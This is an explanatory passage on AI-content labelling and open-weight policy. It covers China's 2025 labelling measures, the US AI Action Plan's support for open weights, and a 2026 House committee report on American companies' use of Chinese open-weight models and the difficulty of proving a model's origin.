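China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to attach two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as a notice at the beginning or end of a text. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and gives the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage but don't require services to watermark the content itself.

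Like the EU's rule, China's labeling measures apply mainly to those who offer a service to the public. They don't require developers to mark weights before publishing them. DeepSeek must label its chatbot's output for users in China, and a Chinese company that builds a public service on DeepSeek's weights must label that service's output.

China's measures go further than EU law once content is in circulation. Social media companies and similar platforms must check files for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or appears to be, machine-made, whereas the EU's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. People who post generated content in China must also declare it, even if they made it with an open-weight model on a private computer. Platforms would find it hard to detect undeclared text, because plain text copied between programs has no metadata.

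China's rules also let a service give a user content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. This form of usage monitoring works only under hosted access, because nobody keeps such a record when people run the weights themselves.

The measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. It is unclear how this would apply to fine-tuning that unintentionally weakens a watermark, but the word "maliciously" suggests that an ordinary downstream developer would not be in violation.

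### US federal policy

The US federal government has no general requirement to mark machine-written text. Its main statement on open models is *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025. The plan supports open-source and open-weight models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and public bodies with sensitive data can run them privately. It calls for agencies to help researchers and smaller companies get computing power. It leaves the decision to release a model to the developer and does not require identification or restrictions from anyone who publishes weights.

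The plan presents American open models partly as a way to spread American values and influence. It also tells the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. A year later, in the dispute that led to the technology companies' open letter, some officials wanted to go further and restrict American use of Chinese models. The White House still supported open weights in general and directed its criticism at covert distillation.

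On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. They warn that companies would need years to remove the Chinese models later. The report's recommendations are not binding.

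If Congress adopted the proposal, Moonshot and Alibaba would lose some influence but would have no new duties. American companies would have to find out what their own and their suppliers' products are built on. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, so customers couldn't have learned from it what the product was built on.

A ban on models from a particular country would therefore depend on proof of origin far more than any of the marking laws do. It would also need to define a Chinese model. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, but Cursor says it did most of the computing behind the model itself. Some of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models descend from Meta's Llama. A heritage test could establish such descent if the suppliers handed over their files, but Congress would still have to decide how much Chinese ancestry would put a model under the ban.
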